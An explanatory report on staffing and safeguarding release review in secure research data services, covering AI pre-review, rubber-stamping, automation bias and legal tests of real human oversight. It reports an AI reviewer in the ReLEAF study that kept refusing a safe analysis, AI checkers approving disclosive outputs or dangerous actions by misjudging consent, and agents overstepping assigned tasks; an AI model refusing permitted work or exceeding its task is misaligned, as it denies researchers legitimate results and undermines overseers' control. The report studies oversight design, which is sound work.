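In the airlock software that the trevor project is designing, an AI agent does the first of two reviews. Under karectl's *Two-Person Review Rule* (2025), the agent automatically reviews every request and can approve it, ask for changes or escalate it. A human then reviews the request, whatever the agent decides. The human reviewer must not be the person who submitted the request or a member of the project. If the agent escalates the request, the reviewer must be a senior checker.

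The agent's verdict determines how much the human has to do. If the agent asks for changes or escalates, the human must review the request in full. If the agent approves, the human may add a short comment and accept its findings without examining each file. The system then records that the human "accepted agent findings", so an auditor can see that no independent check took place.

The rule therefore saves time. A service that used two human reviewers needs only one, and that person may spend very little time on requests the agent approves. The design document gives no figures for the saving and no results from use.

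When the human accepts the agent's findings, the request has two approvals but only one examination. Suppose the agent and the human would each miss 20% of disclosive outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two full reviews would miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if the human accepts every approval by the agent, the miss rate is 20%. A service that receives 20 disclosive outputs would then release 4 of them instead of about 1.

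The rule also directs human effort away from the agent's most dangerous mistakes. If the agent fails to recognise a disclosive table, it approves the request, and the human may accept approved requests without looking at the files. Even a full human review is not completely independent if the reviewer has already read the agent's opinion, or if both rely on the same misleading label. For the two reviews to be independent, the human would have to examine the files and reach a decision before seeing the agent's findings.

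If a project has no senior checker, an escalated request waits until an administrator appoints one. The document's sample code would block escalated requests even when a senior checker exists, because it rejects anyone who belongs to the project and then looks for the senior role in a membership record that the remaining reviewers don't have. A service that adopts the design should test escalation first.

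### The ReLEAF study

The best available evidence on AI pre-review comes from education. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, tested a system for sharing data from a Japanese digital learning platform. Researchers never had direct access to the real data. They explored synthetic data, artificial records based on deliberately blurred statistics from the real ones. They then submitted a research question and a Python function, which the data custodian ran on the real data. A human reviewer decided whether they could download the result.

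OpenSAFELY similarly has researchers develop their code on dummy data before a reviewed run on real records. The dummy data do not reflect patterns in the real data, so they are useful for writing code but not for exploratory analysis. Either approach would suit agents, because an agent that has never seen a real record cannot copy one into a comment, but the results would still need review.

The study had three cycles. The same person, one of the authors and an expert in disclosure control, reviewed every request.

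| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 graduate students | 6 active researchers | 90 undergraduates |
| AI pre-review | Three models judged each request | Optional chatbot | Chatbot that could also answer "unsure" |
| Requests | 38 | 40 | 203 |
| Refused by the human | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Time for most reviews | Not reported | Within 30 minutes | Within 10 minutes |

In the first cycle, students saw the three models' verdicts before choosing whether to submit, and they withdrew eight requests. Several students said they had followed the majority verdict, and the approval rate did not improve over the five weeks. Ito and colleagues therefore replaced the verdicts with a chatbot that could explain its objections and help revise the code.

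Before the second cycle, 17 researchers tried three exercises in judging outputs and got 47% of the answers right. Among those who went on to use the system, a professor got none right and a master's student got all three. The master's student later wanted to find which five weeks of study time best distinguished groups of pupils, and to report how accurately those weeks distinguished them. The AI reviewer refused the analysis because of small groups, and kept refusing it as the student revised the code over several exchanges. The student submitted it anyway, and the human reviewer approved it. If the AI reviewer had been able to block submissions, this safe result would not have been released.

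The human refused 11 requests in that cycle. Some would have disclosed individual data, for example through a scatter plot or a minimum value. The others had project descriptions that still contained placeholder text such as "test".

In the third cycle, the AI reviewer made the opposite mistake. An undergraduate's table grouped pupils by how regularly they used an e-book system and gave each group's average test scores. On synthetic data, the least active group had one pupil. The code hid that pupil's scores but still showed the count of 1. The AI reviewer, which had helped develop the request, approved it. The human refused it because the same layout could single out a real pupil. Classmates might know who that was, and anyone with the average for the whole year could calculate the hidden scores by subtraction.

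A simple minimum count would have caught this table. ReLEAF did not require one, because Ito and colleagues wanted rules that novices could learn quickly. Their result supports running ordinary automated checks before any AI pre-review, and not using the model that helped write an output to review it.

Only a few of the 13 refusals in the third cycle were for disclosure risk. The others were for problems such as programming errors, vague research questions and misunderstandings about which data were available. The 6% refusal rate therefore does not measure how many outputs were disclosive.

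Review times were shorter partly because the reviewer, to save time in the third cycle, did not read the code in detail if the labels and the research question made the output understandable. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes nobody has disguised disclosive figures with false labels. The assumption is even riskier with agents, because an agent can mislabel a column by accident. The undergraduates' analyses were probably also simpler than the researchers', although the length and complexity of the code showed no clear relationship with review time. In the third cycle, tables took longer than other outputs, probably because the reviewer often had to read the code to understand them.

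The study does not report how often the AI reviewer and the human disagreed, so it cannot provide a miss rate or a false refusal rate for AI pre-review. No second expert checked the human's decisions, either. The AI reviewer was a general-purpose model given no worked examples, and one prepared for this task might do better. The study does show that such a model can make both kinds of error, even when given written criteria.

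### Releasing the file that the reviewer approved

After an approval, the airlock has to release the same version of the file that the reviewer read. If it identifies the file only by name, the contents may have changed since the review. For example, an agent updating a project's results might rerun its script overnight and replace the approved table with one that leaves out a single patient. The new table would be released under the old approval, and anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to learn about that patient.

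*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) covers human approval of agent actions in other settings, such as merging software code or publishing translations. The log entry "Alice approved" does not show which version Alice read or which policy she applied. If the agent also holds the credential needed to publish, it can publish without her approval. The paper proposes giving that credential only to a separate gatekeeper program, which checks the approval just before the action.

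Before releasing a file, the airlock would check that the request had gone through the required review, that the file's checksum matched the one in the approval, and that the reviewer had used the policy version fixed for that request. If the reviewer had edited the file, the approval would have to identify the original, the edit and the result. Any later change would invalidate the approval. SACRO and ERICA already calculate checksums, so some services have part of what they need for these checks.

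Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the record-keeping on 271,035 past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. Their system reproduced the correct checksum in all 252,386 cases with a stored file. They did not test it in a working approval system, and their design covers only one decision-maker per approval. A service with two reviewers would need to check that both approvals carried the same checksum. A matching checksum confirms that the file is the one the reviewer approved, but the reviewer may still have been wrong to approve it.

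The same work examined whether an earlier approval could be reused when an identical case came up. In code review, exact matches were so rare that reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. In writing assistance, it would have avoided 72% of reviews, but the reused decision would have differed from the actual human decision in 28% of all cases.

Reusing an earlier approval is especially risky in release review, because a table can become disclosive without changing. A table of 12 patients may be safe to release in March but not in June, if the project has since released a table of 11 of them. The same problem can arise within a day if two reviewers approve the two tables separately. An approval should therefore record which earlier releases the reviewer considered, and the airlock should check for new ones immediately before releasing the file.

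### The record and the appeal

The record should let someone else reconstruct the decision. For the knee table, it would contain the exact file and its checksum, the code, the threshold in force at the time, the automated and AI findings, and the reviewer's reasons. It should also show whether the reviewer examined the file or accepted an agent's findings, as trevor's record does. ERICA's full copies are more useful than a list of file names because an auditor can open them. The service should also keep copies of refused files, but only inside the restricted environment, since some will be disclosive.

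If the reviewer refuses the knee table, the researcher can appeal. Someone other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal, and can consider new information, such as that the six patients came from twenty hospitals rather than one. If the appeal succeeds and the service releases the table unchanged, it should mark the original decision as a false refusal, because the log would not otherwise show the mistake.

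## Staffing the queue and keeping reviewers attentive

Release review needs trained people with enough time for each request. Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and the charity estimates that checking their files by hand would take around 80 full-time reviewers, or one for roughly every 62 researchers. If each researcher sent two requests a month, a reviewer would receive about six every working day. If agents tripled the number of requests and each check took as long as before, UK Biobank would need about 240 reviewers.

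After the first phase, without downloads, Collins plans to introduce a manual checking system "with only limited capacity" later in 2026. By early 2027 he aims to have an automated one that lets researchers take out all their results. The late reopening leaves little of 2026 for the manual stage. The notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform on 16 December.

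Checking only some outputs takes less staff time. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide that draws on a meeting of staff from 15 organisations, reports that most secure environments check everything, but a few check a random selection or limit how much researchers can take out. The guide accepts partial checking where resources are very tight, though how well this works is unknown. Random checks would have been a weak defence for UK Biobank. If reviewers had opened one file in ten, someone exporting a single file of altered records would have had a 90% chance of getting it out.

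### What an automated check can take over

UK Biobank says its automated airlock will use AI to judge whether a file contains results or might contain participant data. That would address exports like those in April, but results can still reveal information about participants through small cells or differencing, so the system will also need to apply the ordinary disclosure rules.

BMJ Group's *Trust without safeguards*, an article critical of UK Biobank, argues that outputs need independent review before release because researchers are not experts in disclosure risk. An AI check would be independent of the researcher, but whether it would be adequate depends on which problems it can detect.

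Software is better than people at some checks. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a study for the EU's statistical office, notes that human checkers show little interest in whether one contributor dominates a total or whether a table omits a category. Dominance is also almost impossible to judge from the output alone, but software with access to the data can calculate it.

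Checks for zeros are harder to automate. A ban on any figure of 0% or 100% would block harmless zeros and be easy to get around. Instead of reporting that 0% of a group went to college, someone could report that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications only. A language model might detect that these figures reveal the same zero, but a simple rule would not.

Differencing is difficult because it can require so many comparisons. Checking a new table against 10,000 earlier releases takes 10,000 comparisons, but checking it against every pair of them takes about 50 million. Green, Ritchie and Smith call the problem unsolvable in theory, because future releases matter too. Every service therefore has to choose which earlier outputs to compare, even with a more capable AI model.

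### Why a queue grows suddenly

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 requests a day. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the mean time from submission to decision:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Requests arriving per day | Share of capacity used | Mean time to a decision | Average number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
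| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, the workload grows by less than a fifth but the time to a decision quadruples, because the reviewer has less spare capacity to clear a backlog. If 10 extra requests build up during a busy week, a reviewer with room for two more a day needs about five days to catch up, while a reviewer with room for only half a request more a day needs about 20.

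The formula assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, that requests arrive independently and at random at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws one because of the wait. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average and applies only while arrivals stay below capacity. At 12 arrivals a day there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by two requests a day on average.

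Real services don't fit these assumptions exactly, so waits can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review began would halve. But agents are likely to submit in bursts, such as 40 tables on a Friday afternoon, which makes the wait longer.

Refusals also use up capacity. Suppose 8 new requests arrive each day and the reviewer refuses a fifth of everything they see, including resubmissions. If researchers correct and resubmit every refused request, the reviewer receives 10 requests a day (8 ÷ 0.8) and has no spare capacity. If many of the refusals are false, the service can shorten its queue by reducing false refusals.

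Sharing a queue also shortens waits. Under the same assumptions, two reviewers with separate queues, each receiving 9.5 requests a day, take an average of two days to decide a request. If they share one queue of 19 requests a day, the average falls to about one day, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. The drawback is that sharing can split a project's requests between reviewers, and a reviewer who sees all of them is more likely to notice two tables that differ by one patient.

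A second full review of every output would halve a team's capacity. The 2024 guide by Green and colleagues recommends two checkers in sequence, so that the second sees only what the first has approved. This saves time, but the guide warns that it could make the second checker overconfident. According to the guide, one checker is enough for analysis code.

### Sorting requests by familiarity

Most requests are routine, and a service can save its experts' time by separating these from the rest. *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, by Alves and Ritchie, adapts a method manufacturers use to sort orders by how predictable they are.

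| Type | Share of requests | Examples | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | Small table above the threshold; regression coefficients | Software, or junior staff following rules |
| Repeater | 10–20% | Graph; large linked tables; table below the threshold with an exception request | Someone who knows the data and has a practical grasp of disclosure risk |
| Stranger | 1–2% | New statistic with no guideline | A specialist who can also write the guideline |
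| Alien | Not estimated | Individual records; quotations or video | A manager who decides whether the service should handle such material |

The shares are estimates based on the authors' experience. A table can also change type. The knee surgery table with a count of 6 is a runner if the researcher simply submits it, because the rule gives an immediate refusal. If the researcher asks for an exception, it becomes a repeater and someone has to weigh the argument.

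Ideally, each type of output is a stranger only once, because the specialist who reviews it decides both whether to release it and how to classify similar outputs in future. For example, after reviewing its first heat map and first box plot, a service might classify heat maps as runners and box plots as repeaters.

Researchers who know that runners get faster decisions have a reason to adjust their tables to meet the rules and to put difficult outputs in a separate request. In the 2024 guide, Green and colleagues say they know of no service that requires researchers to sort their own requests, but they suggest offering the option to those who already submit good outputs. An agent could do the sorting, but software should check that each output labelled a runner meets the rules.

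Two services have automated most of this work. Norway's microdata.no allows only outputs for which it has a rule, and software makes every decision. Its rules are strict, with an initial threshold of 1,000 observations for tables. LISSY, which runs researchers' code on the Luxembourg income and wealth studies, applies simple rules automatically and can send a job to a person. According to Alves and Ritchie, it handled 73,000 job requests in 2018, or about 200 a day, with a small staff.

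Both services give immediate feedback, so users can change a request instead of waiting for a reviewer. An agent could respond to that feedback within seconds and keep adjusting a table until several versions passed, which would make differencing easier. A service that gives agents instant feedback should therefore limit how many versions of a table can leave the environment.

Agents may also change the mix of requests. One of Alves and Ritchie's examples of a stranger is a project that needed a very large number of intersecting tables. An agent can produce such a set in an afternoon, so a service that expects strangers to make up 1% or 2% of requests may need more specialists than it planned for.

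### Time on task

People who check only runners spend their days on outputs that are nearly always safe. They may become less accurate because they check for long periods, see repeated alerts and rarely encounter real problems. Each of these causes has a different remedy, and the main evidence on each comes from other settings.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on time on task to find out why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change over the rest of the two-hour session.

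A double step lasts only a moment, but a reviewer can study a table for as long as needed. Breast screening is a closer comparison, because the expert studies a still image and sets the pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly.

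The mammogram result gives reason to doubt that output checkers become careless after half an hour. It is weaker evidence about someone reading a two-thousand-line script, who has to remember what a variable meant several pages earlier. A service could check whether its own reviewers become less careful by comparing their accuracy early and late in the day.

### Repeated alerts

Automated checks create a different problem if they raise many warnings that reviewers learn to dismiss. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined this in American primary care, using three and a half years of electronic records from 112 clinicians. The clinicians' software warned them about prescriptions and reminded them of recommended care.

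About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a consultation, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

The evidence did not support two common explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians with more patients or consultations were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Acceptance depended more on the number of alerts at the moment of decision, and how many were repeats, than on total workload.

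The study was observational, and an ignored alert is not necessarily a mistake. A doctor may have good reason to dismiss a warning about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. Still, release review could easily create similar conditions. If an agent submits 40 versions of a table with the same small cell, the software will flag that cell 40 times, and the reviewer may miss the one version in which a different cell has failed.

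### Rare targets

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, the volunteers gave up searching sooner.

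Part of this effect may come from the experiment's design. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many of the volunteers had apparently seen the target just after pressing "no" out of habit. But *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that the effect persisted in simulated baggage screening. The screeners could still distinguish dangerous bags from safe ones, but they needed stronger evidence before calling a bag dangerous.

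The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

How far this applies to documents depends on the task. A reviewer can read every cell of a small table, so there is little risk of ending the search too early. Looking for one patient number in a long script is much more like searching a cluttered image. The higher bar for calling something dangerous could affect any judgement, including whether a count of 12 is safe in a particular hospital.

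In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 outputs were disclosive, a prevalence of 2%. Reviewers with a 7% miss rate would release one or two of them, and reviewers with a 30% miss rate would release six. Nobody seems to have measured the miss rate of real output checkers, but the comparison suggests that reviewers will do better on a training exercise full of disclosive tables than on the normal queue.

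### What happened in code review

Software developers already face a large rise in AI-written code that needs human review. In a July 2026 study of code review under this pressure, He et al. found that the merge rate (the share of proposed changes that went into the software) and the revert rate (the share of merged changes that developers later undid) both stayed flat.

These results complicate the claim that more volume leads to worse review. If overloaded reviewers had started approving everything, the merge rate would probably have risen, and developers would have had to undo more of what they merged. A service should not assume that its reviewers are failing just because its queue has doubled.

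However, both rates could stay flat if AI-written code improved enough to offset less careful reviewing. Reverts also depend on someone noticing a fault. Users often notice faulty software, but false releases rarely come to light, so release review has no equivalent of the revert rate.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

It is easy to limit a reviewer's workload but hard to justify a particular number. American federal rules allow a laboratory worker to screen no more than 100 slides of cell samples, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours. Release review has no comparable standard, and Ancker and colleagues' finding on workload suggests that a daily count may not measure what matters.

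Limiting how many requests each reviewer checks per day also lengthens the queue unless the service limits submissions too. If a reviewer who could check 10 requests a day stops at 8 while 9.5 arrive, the backlog grows by 1.5 requests a day. A service that allows agents should therefore cap how many outputs each project can submit and require a person to choose which ones to send. It should also avoid paying reviewers per completed request. The 2024 guide warns that outside contractors paid this way might process requests quickly by rejecting all but the best.

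In Mackworth's experiment, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline, but the breast screening data showed no decline for breaks to prevent. Regular breaks are still sensible because they cost little, but a service should not count on them to reduce its miss rate.

The evidence for rotation is weaker still. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of a related idea. Two experts read each batch, and in half the batches the second expert read the images in a different order from the first. If accuracy fell during a batch, the two experts would be least accurate on different women's images. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the cancer detection rate was 0.88% with different orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within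 what chance could produce.

Rotating reviewers between runners and repeaters might also help because repeaters probably include more real problems. Automated checks can also raise the share of real problems that reviewers see. If software correctly cleared 850 of the 980 safe outputs in the invented example, the remaining 150 outputs would include all 20 disclosive ones, and prevalence in the human queue would rise from 2% to 13%. However, reviewers would not see any disclosive outputs that the software cleared by mistake.

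Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments provide more direct evidence for a remedy. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better standard when they returned to rare targets. A service could apply this by giving reviewers practice outputs or by seeding test items into the normal queue.

Evidence from code review gives some support for keeping requests small. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. The book came from a company that sold code review software, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways. In release review, researchers should make requests smaller by asking for fewer outputs in total. If a researcher splits 40 tables into 10 requests, the reviewer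 still has 40 tables to compare and may find the connections between them harder to see.

To reduce the total, the 2024 guide suggests that reviewers check the statistics alone instead of whole papers, and approve them once instead of at both draft and final stages. It also encourages services to let project members share screens, so they can discuss intermediate results without exporting them. The guide describes the privacy risk as negligible because colleagues see only what is on the screen, but this reasoning does not cover an AI assistant that records the call.

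Cutting false alarms has better evidence behind it than most of these measures. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two American hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. Only one tiered its alerts, displaying them differently according to severity. Doctors there accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but the tiered system did not let them override those alerts. The moderate alerts are a fairer test, and doctors accepted 29% of them with tiering and 10% without it. The hospitals may have differed in other ways.

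A research service could use the same approach by blocking files of individual records outright and listing minor warnings separately. It could also group repeated warnings, so that a small cell in 40 versions of a table appears as one problem with 40 locations. The reviewer would then be more likely to notice if one of those versions also had a different problem.

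## How approval becomes a rubber stamp

Shorter queues and fewer repeated warnings help reviewers who are trying to find problems, but they do much less for a reviewer who sees no reason to look. Even when well rested, such a reviewer can rubber-stamp the first request of the morning. The log will contain the same approval that a tired colleague would have given at the end of the day, although rest would help only the tired colleague.

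### Why a rested reviewer approves without looking

Reviewers often approve a request because everyone expects them to, and nobody will ask them to explain an approval. For example, the data holder has vetted the researcher, the project's last fifty requests were fine, and the paper is due on Friday.

Refusing also takes more work than approving. An approval may take one click, while a refusal needs an explanation, a suggested remedy and perhaps a reply to an appeal. Well-meant record-keeping can widen this gap. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each time a person overrides an AI system, and why. If agreeing with the system needs no reason, a busy reviewer will find it easier to agree. The toolkit also asks organisations to log what reviewers considered in their final decisions,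 and applying this to approvals too would remove the imbalance.

Some reviewers approve material they don't have time to understand, even though they may be conscientious and alert. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a two-thousand-line script can skim the comments for patient numbers but can't work out what the code does. Refusing every such file would halt the service, so the reviewer approves the script.

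Reviewers may also assume that someone else has checked. The researcher trusts the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer trusts the automated checks, and whoever configured those checks expected a person to look at the file afterwards. The two-review rule described earlier formally permits this by letting the human accept the AI agent's approval without opening the files.

AI reviewers can make a similar mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they take effect. Anthropic found that when this model allowed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A hurried output checker could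 make the same error by treating the data holder's approval of a project as approval of every table it produces.

A reviewer may rubber-stamp only part of their work. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment by the regulator ICO, describes a hiring manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. In release review, reviewers would probably neglect the requests that software marks green, because they don't expect to find problems there.

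### What an approval share can show

Approval rates are a poor way to detect rubber-stamping. In the invented service with 1,000 outputs, 20 of them disclosive, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% and a reviewer who opened nothing would approve 100%. The service's actual reviewers approved 93.5%, less than a perfect reviewer would, yet they released a fifth of the disclosive outputs.

Small samples make the comparison even less useful. If 50 outputs arrive each week and each has a 2% chance of being disclosive, even a perfect reviewer would approve everything in about 36% of weeks (0.98 to the power of 50), because there would be nothing to refuse.

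The share of requests approved also depends on who is asking. In the ReLEAF study, the same expert approved about 73% of the researchers' requests and 94% of the undergraduates'. These figures don't show that the expert reviewed the undergraduates' requests less carefully.

An approval share is more informative when something else is known about the requests, such as that the service assigned them to reviewers at random. If one reviewer then approves far more than the others over several months, the difference probably comes from the reviewer. That reviewer may still be right, because the others may be refusing safe tables. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to give them a request they should refuse.

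### How people supervise AI agents

The largest published figures on approval come from software development. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic then switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to auto mode, in which the checking model described above makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

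Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That is plausible, but most commands are routine, and a careful user would approve most of them too. The rise from 93% doesn't show that users became less careful either, because the mix of prompts may have changed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Both approval rates therefore leave out many actions that ran without a prompt.

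Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work. Some of those rejections will only mean that the user prefers another approach. Still, users evidently do read and dispute a proposal when they care about it and can follow it. A research service could therefore have a reviewer discuss the intended tables and study populations with the researcher before the agent runs the analysis, though the reviewer would still have to check the results.

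Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site reporting on another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

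That can be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, since a developer can often undo a bad edit. It doesn't suit release review, because nobody can recall a file once it has left. Users may also need to see mistakes to adjust their trust. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. Output checkers seldom learn that a file should not have been released, so their trust in an agent could keep growing whether or not the agent is reliable.

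Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

This result separates the effects of habit and fatigue better than most results do. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The decline could reflect tiredness or growing habit. But rest breaks could not have prevented the early approvals, when testers already let through roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

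The figure is not an estimate for output checkers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, whereas a research service trains its checkers to look for problems. Anthropic also used the study to justify its switch to auto mode.

Another experiment suggests that bringing the right cases to a person's attention may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action individually, and another wrote standing rules in advance. For a third group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overstepped the task, so none of those 7 could go ahead without the participant's approval.

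*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later study of how software practitioners handle permissions, summarises the outcome. Participants explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions, and the standing rules blocked fewer of them than either of the other methods. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since people can welcome an action they never asked for, so Yan assessed the actions against both the assigned task and the participants' preferences. An output checker has less freedom, because the data holder's rules apply regardless of the checker's preferences.

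### When a machine has already given its opinion

AI pre-review adds another pressure because the reviewer sees a recommendation before deciding. This can cause automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong and other information contradicts it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

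| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

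These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the help from one with the harm from the other. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the numbers directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The review also raises the concern that fluent language models could strengthen the bias, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

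In release review, the most worrying advice is that an output is safe when it isn't. AuntMinnie's trade press report, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes an eye-tracking experiment with radiologists. When the AI system wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the advice affected how they searched as well as what they concluded. A reviewer who reads "no small cells found" may likewise never look at the row that contains one.

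False alarms seem to affect experts less than inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans on which the AI had marked a non-existent aneurysm, the inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave 19 all-clears both times. The study is small, but it suggests that a junior output checker would be more likely than a senior one to refuse a safe table because software flagged it.

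A service can still use AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second medical opinions, cites a review in which clinicians with such help did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures, though results varied widely. Deference can even reduce errors. In the invented service, reviewers missed 4 of the 20 disclosive outputs. If an AI model missed only 2 and the reviewers always followed it, the miss rate would fall from 20% to 10%. But the reviewers would then catch nothing that the model missed, so the service would be paying for human review that added no protection.

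### What the law counts as real review

Regulators have had to decide when a human's part in an automated decision is real. The two sets of rules discussed here cover other decisions, so they don't settle what a research service must do. But both address human review that is only a formality, and a service can use them to test its own review. The ICO's guidance is about decisions that significantly affect a particular person, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. Releasing a table about 545 knee patients is not normally a decision about any one of them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

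Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human should review the decision before it takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. The AI Act's *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

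| Test | What the rules ask for | What a research service could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Both expect the human to be able to reject the system's output | Can a reviewer refuse a senior professor's table without suffering for it? |
| Competence | Both expect the human to understand the system's limits | Does the reviewer know how this type of file can disclose data? |
| Time | The ICO's audit toolkit asks for a manageable caseload and enough time; Article 14 does not mention time | Could anyone read this request properly in the time available? |
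| Information | The ICO expects the human to consider the relevant data; Article 14 expects them to be able to interpret the output | Can the reviewer see the counts, the code and the earlier releases? |

The ICO's draft says the reviewer should meet its criteria for every decision, and it explicitly rejects occasional spot checks. By that standard, a service that opens one file in ten has meaningful human review for a tenth of its files. A reviewer who accepts an AI agent's approval without opening the file would also fall short, because they would not have considered the data behind the approval. The draft also recommends keeping a record of how the human took part, and the two-review rule provides one.

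Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a good system will usually be right, so its reviewers should usually agree with it. The ICO also said reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

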